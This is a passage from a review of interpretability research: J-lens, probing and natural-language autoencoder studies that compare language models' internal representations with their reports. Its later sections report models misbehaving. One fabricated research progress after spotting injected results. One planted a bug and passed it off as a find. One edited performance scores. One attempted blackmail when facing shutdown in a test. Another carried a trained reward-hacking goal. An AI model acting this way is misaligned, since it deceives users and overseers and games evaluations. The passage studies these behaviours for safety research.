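The researchers took their predictions from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, much of the brain consists of specialised systems, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that all of these systems can access. The person can then talk about that information, keep it in mind and use it in unfamiliar tasks. Information outside the workspace can still guide routine behaviour.

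Dehaene, Naccache and the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on neurons, in which information enters the workspace abruptly, in an all-or-none process they call ignition. As evidence, they cite the all-or-none responses to faint sounds that Sergent and colleagues found.

If a language model has something similar, some of its representations should be available for reports and many other uses, but the model should be able to do routine tasks without them.

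### The Jacobian lens

To test this, the researchers needed a way to find representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, has three steps:

1. Take the activation h at layer ℓ and position t. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer's activation, both at that position and at later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian.
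2. Average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 samples of text to get a single matrix, J, for each layer.
3. To read an activation, multiply it by J and then convert the result into probabilities for each token, just as the model does at its last layer.

In symbols:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix that normally produces the token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are the ones that an activation like h tends to make the model output, now or later.

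The averaging matters because a representation can have different effects in different texts. In a text about capitals, a representation of France might make the model say "Paris". Over many texts, such effects should mostly average out and leave a general tendency to say "France". The logit lens, which Li and colleagues used, leaves out J, so it assumes that the middle layers encode words the same way as the last layer. The J-lens gives readable words at earlier layers.

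The method assigns each token a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. Usually only about 25 of these vectors are noticeably active at once. The J-space is the set of states that are sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

The researchers can also use these vectors to swap concepts. Suppose an activation has a strength of 5 along the vector for "spider" and 1 along the vector for "ant". A swap exchanges the two strengths and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

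new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two vectors, c is the pair of strengths (5, 1), and σ reverses the pair to (1, 5). The difference is (−4, 4), so the swap removes four units of "spider" and adds four units of "ant".

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by their depth in the model. J-lens readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38, then tend to be words for abstract concepts, and from about layer 92 are mostly the next token. The researchers call this last group "motor" layers because they drive the output.

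### The same passage after different questions

In the paired-question design, the model reads the same short passage after one of two questions. One asks it to predict the next word, which requires using a property of the passage. The other asks it to name that property. Since the passage is identical, any difference in the readouts from the passage must come from the question.

One passage called for an adjective as its next word. When asked for that word, Claude answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the top ten readouts anywhere in the passage. When asked what part of speech the next word would be, Claude answered "adjective", and adjective-related words appeared in the readouts at three positions. The researchers found the same pattern for tense and four other properties, including tone and British or American spelling.

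Language models can therefore have a report confound too, because asking a model to name a property changes its internal state while it is still reading the text. Researchers who only asked for the label would find it represented inside the model and might conclude that the model needs it to choose the right word.

These are only six examples, though, and a question about parts of speech may bring up words for parts of speech whatever the passage says. Counting how often wrong labels such as "noun" appear would help rule this out. The copying experiments give some reason to suspect it, because just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it.

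Another experiment shows more convincingly that the label and the property can each be present without the other. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They did the same for tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's name in the J-lens readout by several standard deviations. They also built a probe for each property from real examples and removed its J-space component. The instruction moved these probes by no more than about one standard deviation, while real examples moved them by three to six. Real past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by six standard deviations but left the word "past" far down the J-lens ranking.

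### Swapping a language and a line length

The researchers then tested which tasks depend on the label. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question. In a separate experiment, they gave it text with lines of a fixed width, which a model can continue only if it tracks how many characters fit on a line. There they replaced the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties.

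| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |
| Count the characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
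| Continue the text with line breaks | Breaks at about the right column | Breaks at the same point |

Across eight passages, answers to questions about the language followed the swap on essentially every trial, but the swap had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting a change of language. Across eleven passages with fixed line lengths, answers about the number reliably followed the swap, but the line breaks did not.

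"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all the language tasks, so its presence alone didn't show whether the model was using it. Numbers were almost entirely absent while the model continued the text, but they appeared when it had to report the count, and at even more positions when it had to give the count's first letter. The model never writes the number in the first-letter task, so the readout there can't be a signal for a word it is about to write.

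The reason the swaps left continuation unchanged is less clear. In the language experiment, the researchers swapped the vectors only in the question, so the model could still draw on its unaltered activations from the Spanish passage. In the line-length experiment, they made the swap at every position, but the J-space contained almost no numbers to swap during continuation. Neither result proves that continuation never uses the J-space. But the model had the same Spanish passage available for every language task, and the swap changed only some of its answers, so the model seems to get the information in more than one way.

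### Unspoken steps in reasoning

A swap might change both reports and inferences simply because the model internally produces the new word and then answers from it. More interestingly, the model may use the same representations for steps it never writes. For example, replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. On 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps made the matching new answer the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

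The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer, starting at different layers. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer.

If the J-space works as a shared workspace, the same swap should also change the answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent the model gave. In 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct answer for the new concept ranked first 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap worked for 42 of 48 country questions but for none of the 48 number questions.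 It tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly active in the J-space. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

These experiments show that the J-space affects answers, but other representations of the same concept might affect them just as much. The researchers therefore built representations of concepts without using the J-lens and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The model had to think of an item from a category and name it in one experiment, and answer 90 questions, each with an unstated intermediate step, in the other. The J-space part made up only about 6% to 7% of the variance in the naming experiment and about 10% to 15% in the reasoning experiment.

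| What the researchers swapped | New item among top five answers | New reasoning answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The reasoning results are more informative than the naming results, which are unsurprising because the J-lens selects directions that make the model say particular words. In the reasoning results, a small part of the representation did as well as the J-lens vectors, and most of the remainder's effect seems to depend on changing the J-space later. But the 6% figure may overstate this dependence, because holding the J-space at its original values also keeps the original concept active, and that concept can compete with the new one.

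### Ambiguous words

Global workspace theory also predicts that an ambiguous input should settle abruptly on one interpretation when it enters the workspace. To create ambiguity, the researchers replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of the vectors for two countries:

mixed input = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They increased α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from B to A as α increased. From about layer 38, it stayed close to B and then jumped to A at a threshold. Near the threshold, activations in the middle of the model were mostly closer to one country or the other, depending on the sentence, and few were halfway between them.

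This resembles the all-or-none responses in people, and the jump begins at about the layer where J-lens readouts start to make sense. The researchers first measured the jump without the J-lens, so the lens can't have created it. But activations outside the J-space also became all-or-none, though somewhat later and less sharply. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model settles on an interpretation than it is that entering the J-space causes the model to settle.

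### Removing the J-space

Swaps change one concept at a time, so to test what a model can do without most of its J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the model could still output those tokens.

With the heaviest version of this ablation, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It still did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets, scoring well below an intact Haiku 4.5.

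On school maths problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that a model that writes its steps down no longer has to hold them in the J-space, which fits the view of the chain of thought as working memory. If so, taking away the written reasoning can move work into the J-space as well as removing a report. However, the exemption for likely next tokens may explain part of the difference, because it protects an intermediate result the model is about to write but not one it uses silently.

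A lighter ablation made the models' descriptions of their own experience more mechanical. Sonnet 4.5, for example, still narrated its stream of consciousness fluently but used far less language of feeling and sensation. The same happened when it described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support this way of writing in general, so this result gives little reason to think the original self-descriptions were accurate.

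### Assessments missing from the output

The researchers also used the J-lens to examine cases where a model's text might leave out something important. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its reply and made up research progress. While it was reading the results, the J-lens readouts included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". It had apparently recognised that the planted text was an attempt to manipulate it, but it didn't tell the user.

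In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. When Opus 4.6 edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, the readouts included "manipulation".

The researchers also made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had rejected, for example in a choice between animal welfare and cheaper food. Right after the forced choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout. The model still argued for the forced option 88% of the time, and it never argued for its original choice.

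Single words are easy to overinterpret. In one case, Opus 4.6 silently replaced a calculator's wrong result with the right one, but the word "hiding" had appeared before the calculator returned the wrong result. The researchers attribute the word to the prompt, which described tool calls as private. A word associated with deception can therefore come from the situation described in the prompt rather than from an intention to deceive.

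The researchers tested only some of the assessments for an effect on behaviour. In one case, they gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Leverage" appeared in the readouts, but so did "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed a set of J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "test", the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

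Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests a simpler explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses Anthropic invited from outside experts. The ablation may stop the model from writing that it is being tested, which may in turn change what it does. Nanda still expects the ablation to have some direct effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

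The J-lens also revealed a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, which was to get high scores by exploiting biases in the systems that grade its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the readouts even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the goal. Nanda is impressed by this result but warns that such narrow training may keep its subject unusually active in a model, so similar goals may be harder to find in ordinary models. He expects the J-lens to help suggest explanations of odd behaviour, but with many false positives.

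### Dehaene and Naccache's commentary

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that the experiments test, and they exchanged ideas with the Anthropic team while it was still revising the paper. They call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. Like the workspace they propose for the brain, the J-space holds reportable information, has a limited capacity and makes the same content available for many uses. It also seems to matter more for deliberate reasoning than for routine tasks.

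Their first draft listed ignition among the missing features. They regard the experiment with ambiguous words, which Anthropic added later, as evidence of something similar to ignition. They also questioned the J-space's apparent capacity of 25 concepts, since estimates for human working memory are usually three or four items. But many of the 25 are related words. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at once, and only one or two at any single layer.

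Holding a concept and doing arithmetic also interfered with each other somewhat. The answer to a sum reached the top of the readouts in 95% of runs when the model only had to work out the sum, but in 72% when it also had to concentrate on a concept such as citrus fruits.

The theory also predicts specialised workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same activations that carry everything else. Brain activity can sustain itself through loops, but information only moves forward within one pass through a language model. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers, and the tokens the model writes and reads back, may partly make up for this. They doubt that Claude has a sense of a continuous self, because it has no body and keeps no lasting memory of its conversations.

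They proposed giving Claude tests that researchers use with people, including Jacoby's comparison of inclusion and exclusion instructions. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied an answer without naming it, for example by describing a holiday with croissants, a visit to the Louvre and a well-known iron tower. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers used 63 sentences on which it did both reliably and removed the J-lens vector for the implied answer, here "France".

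Removing the J-space representation at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to give that answer or avoid it. Removing the representation at layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told not to. The blindsight patient GY had similar difficulty avoiding the correct answer for stimuli in his blind field. The model seems to need the early J-space representation to avoid the answer, but not to give it.

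The researchers chose sentences on which the model rarely failed, so failures had more room to rise than to fall, and any disturbance might have raised them. To check for this, they removed the vector for another concept of the same kind, and this had a much smaller effect.

Another proposed test was trace conditioning, the version of Clark and Squire's blinking experiment that had a gap and that people classed as unaware failed to learn. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, every sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river". According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results show that removing the J-space makes it harder for the model to predict the last word when more words separate it from the first, but not when the two are adjacent.

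They give no figures. A longer gap may simply make the task harder, so any damage to the model could have more effect. The human result is also open to Shanks's objection about regression to the mean.

### What the lens can miss

The J-lens finds representations by their tendency to make a model say particular words, so these representations are almost certain to influence reports. In the invited commentary, the consciousness researcher Patrick Butlin and three colleagues add that the method should be expected to pick out directions with large internal effects. The finding that many parts of the model read from the J-space may therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose the directions.

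This objection is weaker against the reasoning experiments. A tendency to say "China" doesn't explain why swapping in "China" makes the model give China's capital. Butlin and colleagues accept that some of the model's representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single workspace, since separate mechanisms might make different representations available.

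A more serious worry is that the J-lens may miss reasoning that a model can't easily put into words. In a possible example from the paper, Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Swapping "21" or "42" for another number changed the answer as expected, but swapping "4" or "17" had essentially no effect. The J-space contained the result of the first addition, but the addition seems to have happened elsewhere.

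The lens also reads only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the first third of the model contains nothing reportable or the lens fails to read it. They also acknowledge that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space. A readout that shows nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that the model contains nothing suspicious.

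The researchers have no general way to predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that automatic tasks, as opposed to flexible ones, could be defined for language models as those that don't need it. That definition would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true whatever the results. The claim can be tested only on tasks that researchers classify beforehand, as they could with continuing a passage and naming its language.

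The border between the workspace and the "motor" layers is also uncertain. The researchers placed it near layer 92 because several measurements change there, including how often the readouts match the next token. They call this judgement "somewhat post-hoc" and offer no principled definition of either kind of representation. Next-token predictions sometimes appear in earlier layers too. In the exclusion test, removing "France" at layers 75 to 92, inside the supposed workspace, mainly made the model less likely to write the word, as one would expect if those layers already represented the word it was about to write.

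This problem most affects results that involve a word the model is about to write. When Claude had to think of a sport and name it, the readout just before its answer contained "Soccer", and swapping that for "Rugby" made Claude answer "Rugby". The swap may have changed a choice the model had already made, or it may have changed only the next word. The silent sum, the first letter of the line length and the unstated steps in reasoning are better evidence, because the model never writes the word that appears in the readout.

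### A partial replication

Nanda and two junior researchers tested the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed the lens from only 25 text samples and consider the paper's core claims replicated. Swaps changed the items the model named, though the effect was weak, and telling the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The boundaries between groups of layers were less clear than in Claude.

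Experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thinks the reason may be mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On factual questions with an unstated step, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. This may be because the representations of France and Paris are so closely related in Qwen that changing one partly changes the other. Nanda finds this explanation less likely for Claude because the intermediate swaps took effect earlier there.

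Qwen's vocabulary also includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does this mean". Nanda's team found these tokens in the readouts when the model read ambiguous sentences, and found early evidence that they help the model interpret those sentences. An English vocabulary has no single token for such a phrase, so the J-lens might miss the same state in another model.

Nanda's list of replicated experiments doesn't include the paired questions, the Spanish passages or the line-length task. These three are the most direct tests of the difference between using information and reporting it.

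## Comparing internal signals with the answers a model gives

Researchers can also compare what a model represents with what it reports by scoring both against the truth. They choose questions whose answers they know, train a probe to find the answers in the model's activations, and put the same questions to the model. If the probe is much more accurate than the model, the activations contain information that the model's answers don't reflect.

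### Judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used this design to study post-training, which turns a model that has only learned to predict text (a base model) into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Laubrock compared six open-weight base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions.

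The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 641 German texts, which were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. For each text, Laubrock measured how much more probable the model made the answer "AI" than the answer "human". He then converted the AUC (how often an AI text outscores a human one) to a sensitivity:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

Probes typically reached a d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The models' own answers mostly scored close to 0, which is chance, and often below it. After post-training, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means that, given a random human segment and a random AI segment, it would give the human one the higher "AI" score about three times out of four.

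Reluctance to say "AI" can't explain a score below chance, because it moves the model's cut-off without changing the order of the texts' scores, and d′ depends only on that order. Suppose the model answers "AI" only when a text scores above 0. If a human text scores −4 and an AI text −3, the model gets the AI text wrong only because its cut-off is too strict, and a cut-off of −3.5 would classify both texts correctly. If the human text scores −3 and the AI text −4, no cut-off can classify both correctly.

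The reversed order mostly doesn't show in the model's answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the d′ describes a tendency in its probabilities rather than many wrong answers.

Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the probes may have picked up ordinary features of the wording, and their success doesn't show that the models had worked out who wrote the texts. These features also differ between kinds of text. Probes that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments tended to label the human chat messages as AI and the AI ones as human, with a d′ of about −0.5. A model that applied one rule to every text could therefore do well on news and worse than chance on chats, even if it never represented the right answer internally. Most of the post-trained models did seem to treat long words, nouns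 and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the AI chat messages were less formal than the human ones.

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average, and sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average drop was similar across three wordings of the prompt, but sensitivity fell with all three in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

### Judging negated statements

Post-training improved the models' answers on a different task, in which they had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. With this many statements, the highest d′ the method can give is 4.54.

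| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Gemma base models rarely used either answer word, so their scores are less reliable. But in OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe classified every statement correctly as true or false, while the models' answers largely failed to separate true statements from false ones or reversed the two. This is better evidence of unreported information than the authorship results, because word frequencies can hardly reveal which country a city is in.

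Another probe suggests what went wrong. Laubrock trained it on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it labelled true negated statements false and false ones true, as it would if it detected whether the city and country belong together and ignored the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe labelled them correctly. Laubrock didn't test whether the base models' answer to each statement matched the probe's label.

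### Locating the change inside the models

Laubrock used two methods to find where post-training had changed the judgments. One of them, model stitching, joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. This works without adjustment because both versions started from the same weights.

On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version had −0.04. A combined model that took the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59. The reverse combination scored −0.50. So the early layers matter a great deal, and fine-tuning did more than change how the model words its answer at the end. But both combinations fell outside the range of the two originals, so combining layers from different models has effects of its own. For the negated statements, the change was mainly in layers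 9 to 16.

Activation patching replaces a model's activations at chosen positions in the prompt with those from another version of the model. Halfway through Apertus's layers, replacing the fine-tuned model's activations for the text with the base model's made almost no difference. Replacing those for the question and answer cue that followed the text raised the fine-tuned model's d′ to 0.41, nearly the base model's level.

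Post-training can change how a model's lower layers represent a text, as well as how the model uses that representation when answering. In Apertus, the activations for the text accounted for part of the change in the authorship judgments. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations for the negated statement into the base model reproduced 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents the statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation.

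### Changing the training data

To find out why one judgment got worse and the other better, Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus. He found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test the effect of authorship examples, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles, labeled either correctly or at random.

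| Texts judged | d′ after correct labels | d′ after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same sources | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correctly labeled news made the model worse than chance on chats. Its scores on chats correlated at 0.68 with those of a probe for AI-written news in the original base model, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. The model had apparently learned to use information it already represented, and then applied it to chats, where it predicted the wrong answer. This shows that training data can cause such a reversal, but not that it caused the drop after the developers' own post-training. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce that drop.

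### Vision models that describe a blank image

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked nine open-weight models questions about pictures, then replaced each picture with a black image. A probe distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model. Yet the models invented answers for between 1.1% (Qwen3-VL-32B) and 99.4% (Molmo2-4B) of the black images.

The probe's accuracy does little to explain why some models declined to answer more often than others, since it was nearly perfect both in models that almost always declined and in models that almost never did. A black image is such an extreme input that a probe could probably detect it whatever the model did with it. In eight of the nine models, the probe could detect the difference from the first layer. Hong and Quan claim only that the activations encode that the image is missing, not that the models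 use this information.

Their other measures are closer to the models' behaviour. They checked whether the black image raised the probability of statements such as "The image is completely black", whether it changed the probabilities of the words in the answer, and whether the model still answered the question.

| Effect of the black image | Share of 9,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Statements about a blank image became little or no more probable | 5.6% |
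| They became more probable, but the answer's probabilities hardly changed | 18.6% |
| Both changed, and the model answered anyway | 28.1% |
| Both changed, and the model declined or said the image was blank | 47.8% |

Hong and Quan call the cases where both changed and the model answered anyway "visual sycophancy", although nobody was pressing the models for an answer. Two people read a sample of the responses without knowing how the researchers had classified them. They agreed on 25 of these cases, and in 20 of them the response gave no hint that the image was blank. But some of the questions could reasonably be answered from general knowledge, and the researchers counted those answers as inventions too.

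An earlier version of the paper reported a visual sycophancy rate of 75.9%. It tested whether the model's own response was more probable than a refusal the researchers had written. But a model's own response is almost always more probable than a fixed sentence, even when that response is itself a refusal. The model's own response was more probable in 6,827 of 6,828 cases, and the test classed 98.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's responses as sycophantic although the model had invented only 1.1% of its answers. Hong and Quan withdrew the claim that sycophancy dominates.

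In the corrected results, the larger Qwen2.5-VL model showed more visual sycophancy than the smaller one (40.1% versus 25.5%), but the newer Qwen3-VL models showed almost none. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in post-training caused the drop, though their data can't separate its effect from those of other changes between the generations. Their explanation would fit Laubrock's finding that post-training can repair an answer.

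### Claims about sentience

Nobody knows whether a model is sentient, so researchers can't score its claims about sentience against the truth. They can still check the model's activations for signs that it is being untruthful.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told models to focus on their own focus, without mentioning consciousness, and then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Two GPT models and three Claude models reported an experience in all 50 trials. After control prompts, such as writing about Roman history, every model except Claude 4 Opus almost always denied having one.

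The researchers then looked for signs that the claims were an act. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of components, called features, which people can often interpret. In Llama 3.3 70B, they suppressed or amplified features related to deception and roleplay while the model answered. The model produced claims of being conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features, and in 16% when they amplified them.

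If the claims were roleplay, amplifying roleplay should produce more of them. Berg and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be roleplaying when they deny having experiences. They also tested the same features on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, which suggests that the features are related to truthfulness in general. But this comparison doesn't show that the model is more truthful with the features suppressed than when it is unaltered. And the features affected claims of consciousness only after the self-referential prompt, so the result doesn't show that the usual denials are insincere. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay.

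Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, measured activations without changing them. They asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", along with versions about humans and about language models in general. They then used classifiers trained on questions with known answers to estimate whether the model represented "yes" as true.

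Such a classifier might just detect the word the model is about to write. To prevent this, Kaiser and Enderby included training examples in which the model had to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. They also included questions about dangerous knowledge that models probably have but tend to deny having. Of three kinds of classifier, only logistic regression remained reliable when they forced the model's answers on the sentience questions. The table gives the average probability of "yes" in the model's output, followed by the classifier's estimate.

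| Model | Humans are sentient | The model is sentient | The model is sentient, after a self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.27 |

The classifier's results mostly matched the denials, so Kaiser and Enderby found no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. A self-referential prompt like Berg and colleagues' made the models more likely to say "yes", mainly on a few questions such as whether they can attend to their own mental states. But it also lowered the probability of "yes" on questions about humans, from 0.96 to 0.68 for Qwen and from 0.96 to 0.62 for Llama, so part of the effect may be a general loss of certainty.

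The significance of this agreement depends on whether the classifier would have detected an untruthful denial. It gave a high probability of "yes" when Qwen3-32B denied having knowledge about fraud and hacking, topics the classifier was not trained on. However, these questions had the same form as the ones about dangerous knowledge in its training, and the researchers assumed in each case that the model had the knowledge. The classifier could have learned to predict "yes" for questions of that form, and nobody can check its accuracy on sentience itself.

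The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that suppressing the deception features may change what the model represents as true, making it represent itself as sentient rather than stopping it from lying. Running their classifier while suppressing those features would help test this. The result would still only be about what the model represents about itself, which could be wrong.

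### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can detect only the property that researchers trained it to find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences without a chosen property. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two altered copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. The researchers train the two together to make the recovered activation as close as possible to the original, and measure success as:

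variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and the trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. To make them readable, the researchers first train the system on summaries Claude wrote of the text before each activation, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

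The researchers checked several descriptions by other means. In one test, a note in the prompt indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 would be rewarded for even numbers, and the model gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Its answer didn't mention the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change to the activation did. The edited description didn't include a request for odd numbers, so the edit probably affected something the model uses to choose its answer.

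The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading, and these did not become less common during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and confirming them with other methods.

### Whether the descriptions are another kind of report

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, discusses the method under the heading of what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the descriptions it produces are another verbal report, with the same problem as a chain of thought or a person's account of their own reasons. They say that in each case people take the fluent account that accompanies a process as a true description of it, although nothing has required it to be one.

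Their argument depends on the difference between identifying an activation and saying what it does. One of their examples is a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words of regret such as "sorry" and that it reflects a decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If so, the researchers could delete the second, or replace it with something false, and get about the same score.

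*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two autoencoders on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The second explained almost as much of the variance as the first (68% compared with 70%), although 99.3% of its claims were implausible given the text. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, which is the part of a description that matters most for reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims were plausible. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better, with 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details judged plausible.

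Editing a description and watching the model's behaviour, as in the test with even numbers, is a better check than reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept that editing shows the activation affects the choice, but doubt it shows that the activation is a belief about rewards rather than, say, a representation of the instructions.

The problem is greatest where researchers most want to use the method, because nobody can independently observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of a model's activations mentioned testing more often during safety tests than during ordinary use, even when the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the tests more realistic reduced these mentions. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing an artificial-looking prompt would produce the same results, whether or not the model believed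 it was being tested.

They propose three conditions for using the descriptions as evidence. Researchers should test claims about what an activation does by changing the activation, list those claims separately from the words that only identify it, and demand stronger evidence when a mistake would have worse consequences. They would treat a claim about an activation's role as a hypothesis until it passes such a test.

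## Testing self-reports by planting a known internal state

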